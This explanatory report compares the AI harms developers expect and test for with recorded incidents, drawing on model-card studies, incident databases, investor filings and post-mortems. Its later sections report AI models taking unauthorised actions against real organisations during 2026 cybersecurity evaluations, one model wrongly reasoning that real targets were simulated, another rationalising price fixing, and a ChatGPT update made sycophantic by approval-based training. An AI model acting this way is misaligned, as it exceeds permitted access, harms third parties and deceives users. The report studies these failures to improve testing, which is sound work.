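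If this argument is right, leaving a hazard off the list is especially dangerous, because nobody can add it after the catastrophe. Yet in the same review, most of the 12 companies assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Companies that take the argument seriously should spend more on open-ended searches than their frameworks promise.

Other people would start with harms that are already happening. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues argued for this in a 2023 statement responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They pointed to exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power, and blamed the people and companies who deploy these systems. Present harms have identifiable victims who need help now. Evaluators can also compare their test results with what happens to users, which they can't do when testing for an unprecedented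 catastrophe.

Some critics add that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public's worries but much weaker evidence about laboratories, where a researcher who spends a month testing for biological weapons risks can't spend that month on anything else.

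The two sides may be exaggerating their differences, because much of the engineering is the same. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed research on AI safety and argued that it extends established work on making technology safe. Monitoring and incident reports, for example, are useful for harms of any size. Anthropic wants evidence that its models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users, as part of its case that they won't help bring about a global catastrophe. The same evidence would also matter to someone asking a chatbot for medical advice. But shared methods don't determine how to divide a budget, and some tests, such as a trial with novices in a biology laboratory, have little to do with everyday harms.

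Finally, some researchers think testers concentrate too much on the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how people and organisations change than on capability. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, a bank's payment checks may matter more to a fraud victim than whether a model refused to write the fraudulent email.

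OpenAI makes a similar argument about persuasion, and Google DeepMind relies on society's ability to adapt when it discusses manipulation and cyberattacks. The approach seems least suited to harms that spread faster than institutions can respond, such as an epidemic. Developers' work still matters under this approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risks depend on the choices of both the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He thinks that whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

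### Is "only catastrophe counts" a folk theory?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold that the most severe risks deserve their own thresholds and safeguards. They have written down this position and their reasons for it, so critics can argue with it. None of the three claims that only catastrophes matter. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and leaves others to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have separate measures for less severe harms.

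Some of the beliefs behind OpenAI's framework are closer to folk theories. The framework requires a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, so OpenAI seems to assume that people will notice slow harms in time to correct them. This may be true of a network of fake accounts, but it's less likely with a chatbot that gradually changes what its users believe, since they may not notice the change. The framework offers no evidence that people generally catch slow harms in time.

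The position could also become a folk theory among employees who didn't write the framework. An engineer who sees that only certain results can delay a launch might conclude that other results matter little. Finding out whether this happens would require interviewing the people who run the tests and examining which tests they chose and which they dropped. The incentive does exist at OpenAI, where a tester could report that a new model was unusually manipulative, but the company has published no level of manipulation at which it would hold the model back.

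## How do the harms developers expect and test for compare with those that occur?

Developers often write down what might go wrong with a model, and other people collect reports of what did go wrong. Comparing the two is a rough check on developers' expectations.

### Warnings on model cards

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with data from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. Many models come with a model card, a short document about their uses and limitations. The researchers downloaded 461,181 cards in July 2024 and picked out the sections on risks, bias, misuse and similar topics. They had a language model list the risks and sort them into seven categories. In checks on small samples, the model's results agreed with those of human reviewers 90% of the time for listing risks and 84% for sorting them.

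The study used the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, to find out which harms researchers expect. For harms that had already occurred, it used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures that covered 869 incidents by January 2025.

| Kind of risk or harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
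|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxicity | 44% | – | 27% |
| Capability failures | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

(Bias and capability failures together make up the other 40% or so of the researchers' list.)

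Malicious use makes up 22% of recorded incidents but only 4% of developers' mentions, while bias and toxicity make up 27% of incidents and 44% of mentions. If recorded incidents are the right standard, developers devoted too small a share of their mentions to misuse and too large a share to bias.

The ratios compare shares of warnings with shares of incidents, so they don't show that developers underestimate the chance of misuse by a factor of 5.5. A developer who adds three warnings about bias to a card lowers the share of warnings about misuse without becoming less worried about it. Malicious use accounts for 4% of the 37,401 mentions, or about 1,500 warnings, and 22% of the incidents, or about 190.

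The harms that most concerned developers, bias and capability failures, also occurred. They made up 81% of developers' mentions of harm and 51% of the incidents. In one incident, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. In another, the first woman in Google's image results for "CEO" was a Barbie doll, after 11 rows of men.

The gap is clearest for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which accounted for 15% of incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. One developer of a text-to-video model had warned that it "outputs realistic faces", which is accurate but too vague to help testers much. Developers were sometimes much more precise about technical limits, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (word fragments) or "biases toward anime female characters".

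Red teamers mostly look for attackers, whereas developers who write model cards seem closer to believing that harm starts with a model error. That belief fits fraud poorly, because a criminal who wants a convincing fake face needs the model to work well.

### How much can model cards reveal?

Very few developers wrote anything informative about risks. Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14%, had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, including 52,983 where the developer had left the default template unfilled. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, are the only evidence here of what developers think.

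Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact copies, perhaps because people who adapt an existing model often keep its card. Rao and colleagues included the copies in their comparison, arguing that the same harm can also appear in many news reports. This isn't a very good parallel, since the AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event into one incident. But they also report the same figures, 44% for bias and 37% for capability failures, for their catalogue of 2,863 unique risks, so copying probably doesn't explain why developers emphasize these two.

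Developers may have tested for a risk that a card doesn't mention. A company might keep the results to itself, or a developer might have found no problem and seen no reason to mention the test. Developers can also warn that a model "should not be used as a substitute for professional legal advice" without testing how bad its legal advice is. The cards are therefore some evidence of which hazards developers list, but very little evidence of what they test.

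The near absence of overreliance also has a reasonable explanation. Somebody who uploads a general language model doesn't know whether it will end up in a spreadsheet or a companion chatbot, whereas incidents usually involve finished products. The incidents also include robots, which have little in common with the language models that dominate Hugging Face.

### Incidents are events that made the news

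The incident figures are also limited, because they include only harms that journalists have covered. Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them. The OECD's monitor looks for clusters among the more than 150,000 articles that a news service processes every day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

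The shares also don't measure severity. A fatal crash and the Barbie search result each count as one incident, so a category with 22% of incidents needn't cause 22% of the damage. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes another criticism, that news reports are of limited use for learning how the people who deployed a system went wrong.

The order of the categories depends on who classifies the incidents and when. Rao and colleagues ranked malicious use third, but a separate automated classification on the AI Incident Database's site ranks it first, with 283 incidents, ahead of system failures with 261 and discrimination and toxicity with 219. Malicious use is common in both classifications, which matters more here than its exact rank.

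The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline* also shows that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* places 329 of 426 malicious-use incidents in that category, and the most common purpose of the systems involved in incidents was making deepfake videos. Developers' cards were also giving more weight to malicious use, which had made up only about 1% of the risks they listed in 2022. But a developer who still relied on the 2024 cards would be preparing for an outdated mix of harms.

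TIME reported that recorded cases of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents arising from people's interaction with computers rose, including "ChatGPT psychosis", in which users apparently lose touch with reality. Some of these trends may reflect what journalists find interesting. AI seems unlikely to have suddenly become less discriminatory, and the rise in interaction incidents may be partly real and partly due to reporters having a name for the problem. Rao and colleagues counted only incidents that were in the database by January 2025, so their 2% share for overreliance misses most of that rise.

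### What companies tell investors

Listed companies also put their expectations in writing for investors, because US securities law requires them to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings before and after each incident. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing.

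Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms that same month cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

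Companies covered fraud better in the filings than on the model cards, disclosing the relevant risk in 58% of cases. The proportion of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but it barely fell for harms to society as a whole.

Companies write these documents to inform investors and avoid lawsuits, so they have no reason to include harms that cost them nothing. That makes the documents only indirect evidence of what engineers believe. Still, the omissions suggest priorities similar to those of the IBM developers, who ranked risks largely by their effect on the business. An engineer who started from the company's official list of risks would probably leave out the same harms.

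### Do 69% of harms come from human interaction?

De Miguel Velazquez (2025) writes in *Beyond Templates* that 69% of real-world AI harms occur in interactions between people and AI, but that under 10% of safety evaluations address such harms. The two figures come from different studies and measure different things, so together they do not establish a large gap in coverage.

The 69% comes from *Decoding Real-World AI Incidents*, a 2024 article by De Miguel Velázquez and three colleagues. The article sorted cases from the AI Incident Database by where the harm arose, using three layers that researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed. The capability layer concerns the model and its outputs, the human interaction layer concerns what happens when people use the model, and the systemic layer concerns effects on society, the economy and the environment.

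The human interaction layer is very broad. Rao and colleagues followed the 2024 article's method, and they told the language model to include in this layer both how easily people can use a model for malicious ends and whether a system does its job at the point of use. A deepfake scam could therefore count as a human interaction harm, and so could a tool that fails in practice. When Rao and colleagues sorted the same database by type of harm, only 2% of incidents concerned overreliance or loss of agency. So the 69% doesn't measure how common harms like the lonely chatbot user's are.

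In a newer count using the same three layers, *Whose Risks Count?* assigned 1,107 of its 1,901 incidents to capability, 472 to human interaction and 315 to systemic effects. Human interaction therefore made up about 25% of the total, compared with 69% in the earlier count.

The samples partly explain the difference. The newer study included only incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator, and five of these companies accounted for 76% of the incidents. It left out OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The coders may also have distinguished bad outputs from bad interactions differently. For example, when a chatbot gives dangerous advice and somebody follows it, a coder could reasonably choose either label.

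### Do under 10% of evaluations address it?

The other figure comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They gathered every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported that 85.6% of the evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

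*Beyond Templates* dates the figure to 2024, but the figure describes the autumn of 2023. A follow-up, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), extended the search only slightly, to evaluations published by mid-December 2023. It systematically searched academic databases and companies' documents, found more than 200 evaluations, and again concluded that tests of human interaction and systemic effects were rare. Many of the same people worked on both reviews, and the follow-up covered only English publications. Since then, companies have run some larger user studies, such as Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation.

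Both reviews counted published evaluations. A benchmark that every laboratory uses counts once, the same as a test that its creators ran on one model and never used again. The reviews left out tests that companies kept private.

Dividing one percentage by the other would also be a mistake because evaluators can test for the same harm at any layer. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of hazardous information, where evaluators can check whether a model produces dangerous biological instructions (capability), whether people using it as a laboratory assistant might assemble something dangerous by accident (human interaction), or how a new pathogen might spread (systemic impact). A test of whether a model will write a fraudulent email belongs to the capability layer, even if the fraud counts as human interaction.

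There is better evidence that testing a model without users misses some problems. *Beyond Templates* cites a study in which language models did almost perfectly on a medical benchmark, but accuracy dropped when people used them. The benchmark measured what the models knew, but a patient also has to describe the right symptoms and understand the reply.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies three reasons for failures like this. Most evaluations examine one prompt and one answer, but some behaviour emerges only later in a conversation. In one experiment, models expressed human-like desires only after several turns. Evaluations also tend to assume all users are alike, even though researchers have found models respond with more toxicity to African American English than to standard American English. Finally,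 most evaluations measure the model's words but not their effect, so an evaluator can label a reply manipulative without knowing whether it would change anybody's decision.

Studying people is slow and expensive, which is a good reason not to do it for every release. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest first running an experiment with people to establish that a particular model behaviour causes a particular harm, then testing new models for that behaviour automatically. This could work well for behaviours like flattery, provided that they still cause the harm as models and users change.

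### What developers publish about social effects

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A 0 meant no evaluation, and a 3 meant one that a reader could properly understand.

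Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. The method probably exaggerates this difference, because the researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations on these topics. A paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in more detail than a launch report that covers many topics. Even so, the developers' average is low, since a score of 1 means only a vague mention.

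Reuel and colleagues also found that developers were reporting less about bias and the environment. Reports released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on the environment, and those from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The decline for bias was less steady. The average fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the spring of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, which had only 11 models.

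Developers had already shown that they could report on environmental impact, and they could presumably still measure energy use three years later. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from model developers. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Another said that bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". These developers knew about the risks, so ignorance doesn't explain why they didn't report on them.

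Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent attention. Interviewees thought it was easier to define and measure than other social effects, and that companies feared for their reputations. At the other extreme, only about 8% of developers' reports covered the labour of data workers and moderators. Outsiders can't easily assess this themselves, because they don't know whom a company employed or what it paid them.

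These scores can't be used to update the 9.1% figure. Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations of effects on people and society, such as trust and inequality, because those effects depend on how people use the model. They also scored how fully developers reported their tests, not how good the tests were, so a company could run an excellent bias test and still score 0 if it published nothing.

### Testing the wrong population

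A test can be sound and still miss a harm because its designers had only some of the users in mind. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this the threat-model coverage gap, the difference between the population a threat model is written for and the population that uses the system. The paper responds to studies in which automated red teaming found more vulnerabilities than people did, and more cheaply. Gaikwad accepts those results but points out that the programs searched a fixed list of harms, and a more thorough search of that list doesn't reveal that it is incomplete.

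Cryptographers had a similar experience. For about two decades, academics judged a system mainly by whether its mathematics was secure. In 1993, Ross Anderson studied cash machine fraud and found that criminals had exploited faulty implementations, setup mistakes and bank procedures, and had hardly ever broken the mathematics. Researchers with other backgrounds later found that an attacker could work out a secret key from how long a computer took to use it or how much current the computer drew. Mathematicians had looked for mathematical attacks, much as machine-learning engineers look for errors in a model.

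In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. The agency meant to protect them, but the policy left doctors with much less evidence about doses and side effects in women. Manufacturers likewise calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Researchers had already documented the problem in 2005, but that wasn't enough to get it fixed.

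Gaikwad looked for a comparable gap in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 75 harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, so testing only in English would have found no failures. It gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 375 translated requests, or 9.3%.

The result is suggestive but modest. A program judged which answers were unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. The statistical test also treats the 375 requests as independent, although they are 75 requests repeated in five languages. More importantly, translating an existing list can't reveal a kind of harm that the list leaves out. The experiment shows that a known harm can reappear in an untested language, but an automated red teamer could also find this if instructed to test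 in Swahili. Gaikwad's larger claim, that people from other backgrounds find whole categories of harm that programs miss, is supported mainly by other research and the historical parallels.

Companies could close such gaps by learning from incidents after release. Gaikwad agrees that this helps, but notes that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Harm caused by a chatbot in Yoruba is less likely to be tested for or recorded in a database, so test results and incident records can match even when both miss it.

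### Harms that leave no incident

Even a database with perfect coverage of the world's news would miss most slow harms. A news story needs an event, and usually a victim who can connect it with the technology. If a chatbot made 1% of its 100 million users lonelier, it would affect a million people, possibly without producing a single story, because each of them would have other plausible reasons for being lonely. When harms do make the news, their timing can be hard to establish. *Whose Risks Count?* had no date for when the harm began in 865 of its 1,901 incidents, so it used the date a database recorded them.

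Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks researchers raise but 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues attribute the gap to the researchers' foresight, because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may well be right, but the incident counts can't confirm it, because the counts would look much the same if the researchers were worrying about harms that will never happen.

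Incident counts are less useful for unprecedented harms, because the count is zero until the first one occurs. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5% every year, there would still be about a 60% chance of ten years passing without one (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so a decade without a catastrophe would be poor evidence of safety. It would be even weaker evidence if the models in the tenth year were far more capable than those in the first.

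A low incident count can also mean that testing works. If laboratories test whether their models will help with biological weapons and block the dangerous answers, the tests may be the reason there are no incidents. A manager who divided the testing budget according to last year's incidents would then cut the tests that had prevented the most harm.

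## What do incident investigations reveal about earlier assumptions?

Incident databases count harms but rarely record what a system's builders expected or how they tested it. Post-mortems, or written investigations of an incident, sometimes do. They exist for Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, and several cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which AI models reached real organisations' systems. These post-mortems show what people had assumed, which tests they ran and which they lacked, whether anyone had raised the problem, and what they changed afterwards.

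When a test is missing, nobody may have foreseen the harm, people may have foreseen it but not tested for it, or someone may have noticed signs of it that others discounted. A belief that keeps engineers from thinking of a hazard explains only the first case.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

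The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the collision between an Uber test vehicle and a pedestrian. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more complicated explanation than the NTSB statement that Rappler quoted shortly before the agency reached its conclusions. In that statement, the NTSB said the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which makes it sound as if Uber's engineers simply assumed that people cross only at crossings.

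The software predicted an object's path from its recent movements and from a goal typical of that kind of object. For example, it assigned a car in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross in the middle of the block, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and could measure their speed.

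The Uber test vehicle that killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. At each switch it discarded the record of her movements, so it mostly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. The software's rule that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks does reveal an assumption about where people walk, but the software never applied that rule to her, and the discarded record seems to have mattered more.

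People did walk in that area. The road's central strip had decorative brick paving that looked like a path, although there were signs against crossing there. The city counted 66 pedestrians along the stretch in one day that June, though a nearby music event had probably raised the number. Ten years of crash records listed no injured pedestrians, so a team that chose its tests from past accidents would have had no reason to worry about the spot.

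Uber's more important assumption was that a human would catch the error, which some of the start-up employees Hopkins and Booth interviewed also believed. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over if necessary. But the car did not alert the operator when the second began. If the software calculated after that second that it could no longer avoid a crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

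The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It considered the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

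Uber had removed other protections. Less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise used two. During tests, Uber switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The company had a camera pointed at the operator, and its staff could have used the recordings to check whether operators were watching the road. The NTSB found that staff rarely did so. This check is probably the clearest example of a missing test in the case, and it would have needed no new technology.

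The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. It found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency. But it described the software's limitations, including its failure to predict the path of someone crossing midblock, as an "anticipated" risk that Uber had managed inadequately.

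After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software so that it keeps an object's movement record when it reclassifies the object, and brakes even when it can't avoid a collision. Fortune reported that Uber told investigators the revised software would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Engineers who revise software after a crash presumably make sure it can handle that crash, so Uber's claim is weak evidence about how the software would handle a different one.

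### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) what had gone wrong.

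OpenAI had run many tests before the launch. Automated evaluations measured the model's personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Experts chatted with the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users to compare their reactions with those of people using the old one.

The OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". Many red teamers share this attacker-based view, but the company also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It measured hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception too, though mostly to track progress rather than to decide whether to launch.

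OpenAI ran no evaluation before release that specifically measured sycophancy. It was at least aware of the hazard, because its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not yet added their work to its pre-launch checks.

Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' vague unease and the favourable results from the automated evaluations and the user trial. It launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

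This decision relied on another assumption, that a model people like is good for them. That is often reasonable, since people tend to dislike wrong or useless answers, but it fails badly for flattery, which is harmful partly because it is pleasant. The same assumption had probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and it believes these ratings helped weaken another signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial was therefore a poor check on the training, since both relied on users' approval.

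OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a number. In October 2025, about six months after the sycophantic update, it announced it was also adding users' emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for new models.

### Tests that reached real systems

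Uber's crash happened during a test, and the operator was in the car because Uber knew that a test drive could hurt someone. People who test language models have had less reason to worry about this, since a bad answer in a laboratory usually harms nobody. In 2026, several organisations discovered that their tests could also do damage.

The tests were cybersecurity exercises in which a model tries to obtain a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's network. Evaluators run them before release to learn how dangerous a model could be if misused, and they usually switch off the safeguards that customers get.

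Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open without either company's knowledge.

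Anthropic acknowledged that an exercise containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real. The company had focused on whether the exercise contained anything worth protecting, but a capable model with a way out of the exercise could itself be dangerous.

Nobody had properly verified every possible internet connection beforehand or watched the logs in real time, and either check could have exposed the mistake. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the effort had missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran.

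The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a different mistake. It deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools and so the test would resemble a real attacker's situation. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, that models had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence that this caused harm, but in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

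AISI had considered the risk of internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also hadn't explicitly told the models to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

Anthropic and Irregular thought the test was harmless because it was sealed, while AISI thought an unsealed test was safe enough because the models would stay within the task. Checking the connection would have corrected Anthropic and Irregular's belief but not AISI's, since AISI already knew the connection was open.

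Both organisations changed how they test. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the environment before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor each run as it happens. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If the environment turns out to have internet access, the instruction still applies, but the false statement may lead a model to treat a real system as part of the exercise.

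AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access. Open access had been standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets out a stricter principle, that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether models "behave as expected". Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release testing.

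The incidents also led to new tests of the models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI checked whether it would take similar unauthorised actions in an environment simulated entirely by another language model, so no real person was at risk. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model took such actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

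In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators against excusing bad behaviour in a simulation on the grounds that the model seemed to know nothing was real. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

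### How much had people foreseen?

Most of the incidents involved more than one oversight, so the table categorizes each oversight rather than each incident.

| Case | Not foreseen | Foreseen but not adequately tested or managed | Noticed but discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | How inattentive a lone operator could become | Software failing to predict a midblock crossing | |
| ChatGPT update | | Sycophancy; emotional reliance | Testers' feeling that the model was off |
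| Anthropic's exercises | An open connection in a supposedly sealed test | | Milder recklessness in earlier models |
| AISI's exercises | Models targeting real people | | The general risk of internet access |

Some of these placements are debatable. Uber, for example, required operators to watch the road and had installed a camera, so it must have foreseen some inattention. It apparently underestimated how much worse inattention would be with only one person in the car.

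The entry on Anthropic's earlier models is also a judgement call, because the company had seen Claude models act recklessly or reason their way to a convenient conclusion but didn't know how severe the consequences could be. It had already published examples, including a business simulation in which a model rationalised fixing prices after previously describing the practice as unethical. But it had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within the exercise's limits.

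"Discounted" can also sound too harsh. AISI's policy of allowing internet access may have been sensible when models were too weak to do much with it, and may have become dangerous because the institute kept it as models improved. A folk theory based on experience with one generation of models can go out of date in the same way, even if the people who hold it have years of uneventful tests to support it.

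### Would anyone have seen it coming?

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once they know it happened. It makes post-mortems hard to interpret, because an investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the few remarks and data points that suggested it was coming. At the time, these were mixed in with many others that turned out not to matter.

The testers' unease at OpenAI is a good example. Suppose a company releases 20 updates, its testers feel that 8 of them are slightly off, and one of those 8 goes badly. Investigators will find a warning that managers ignored, but acting on every such warning would also have held back seven harmless updates. OpenAI gave no figures for how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so it's hard to judge how unreasonable the decision to release the update was, although the company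 calls it the wrong call.

The NTSB's timeline of the Uber crash has a similar effect. It lists the software's classifications by seconds before impact, and a reader will naturally wonder why the car didn't brake. Those times could be worked out only after the crash. For most of those seconds, the software was tracking an object that it didn't predict would enter the car's path.

Hindsight bias probably makes the "not foreseen" column of the table too short. In a large company, someone has usually mentioned almost every hazard, so an investigator who searches for a mention after an accident is likely to find one. The hazard may then be counted as foreseen even if the mention was a remark in a meeting three years earlier that nobody could have used as a forecast.

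Written records from before an incident help reveal earlier assumptions. A test plan shows what the team intended to look for, whatever its members later remember. Investigators of the Uber crash had this kind of evidence because they could examine how the software worked that night, but readers of OpenAI's account have to trust its summary of what staff had discussed.

Investigators can also test an explanation by checking what would have happened under different conditions. Anthropic did this by rerunning its models from chosen points in the incidents with altered evidence. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model did not meaningfully change its actions when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Investigators cannot use this method to find out whether one more worried tester would have changed the outcome of OpenAI's launch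 meeting.

### Can companies be trusted to explain their own mistakes?

The NTSB had little reason to protect Uber, because the agency doesn't assign blame and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. But it depended on Uber for much of the data from the car.

OpenAI and Anthropic, however, were investigating themselves, and a company describing its own assumptions has customers, regulators and possibly courts to think about. Saying that it never imagined a harm is usually less damaging than admitting that it knew of the risk and launched anyway. A company may therefore exaggerate how surprising a harm was, and readers studying engineers' beliefs could mistake this excuse for what the engineers believed.

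OpenAI, for instance, wrote in a post-mortem that even a year earlier it hadn't seen people use ChatGPT as much for deeply personal advice. The company is in a good position to know, and this may well be true, but it's also convenient for OpenAI. The same post-mortem mentions that the company's researchers were already studying emotional reliance, so OpenAI evidently knew about the hazard, even if it had underestimated how many users were exposed to it.

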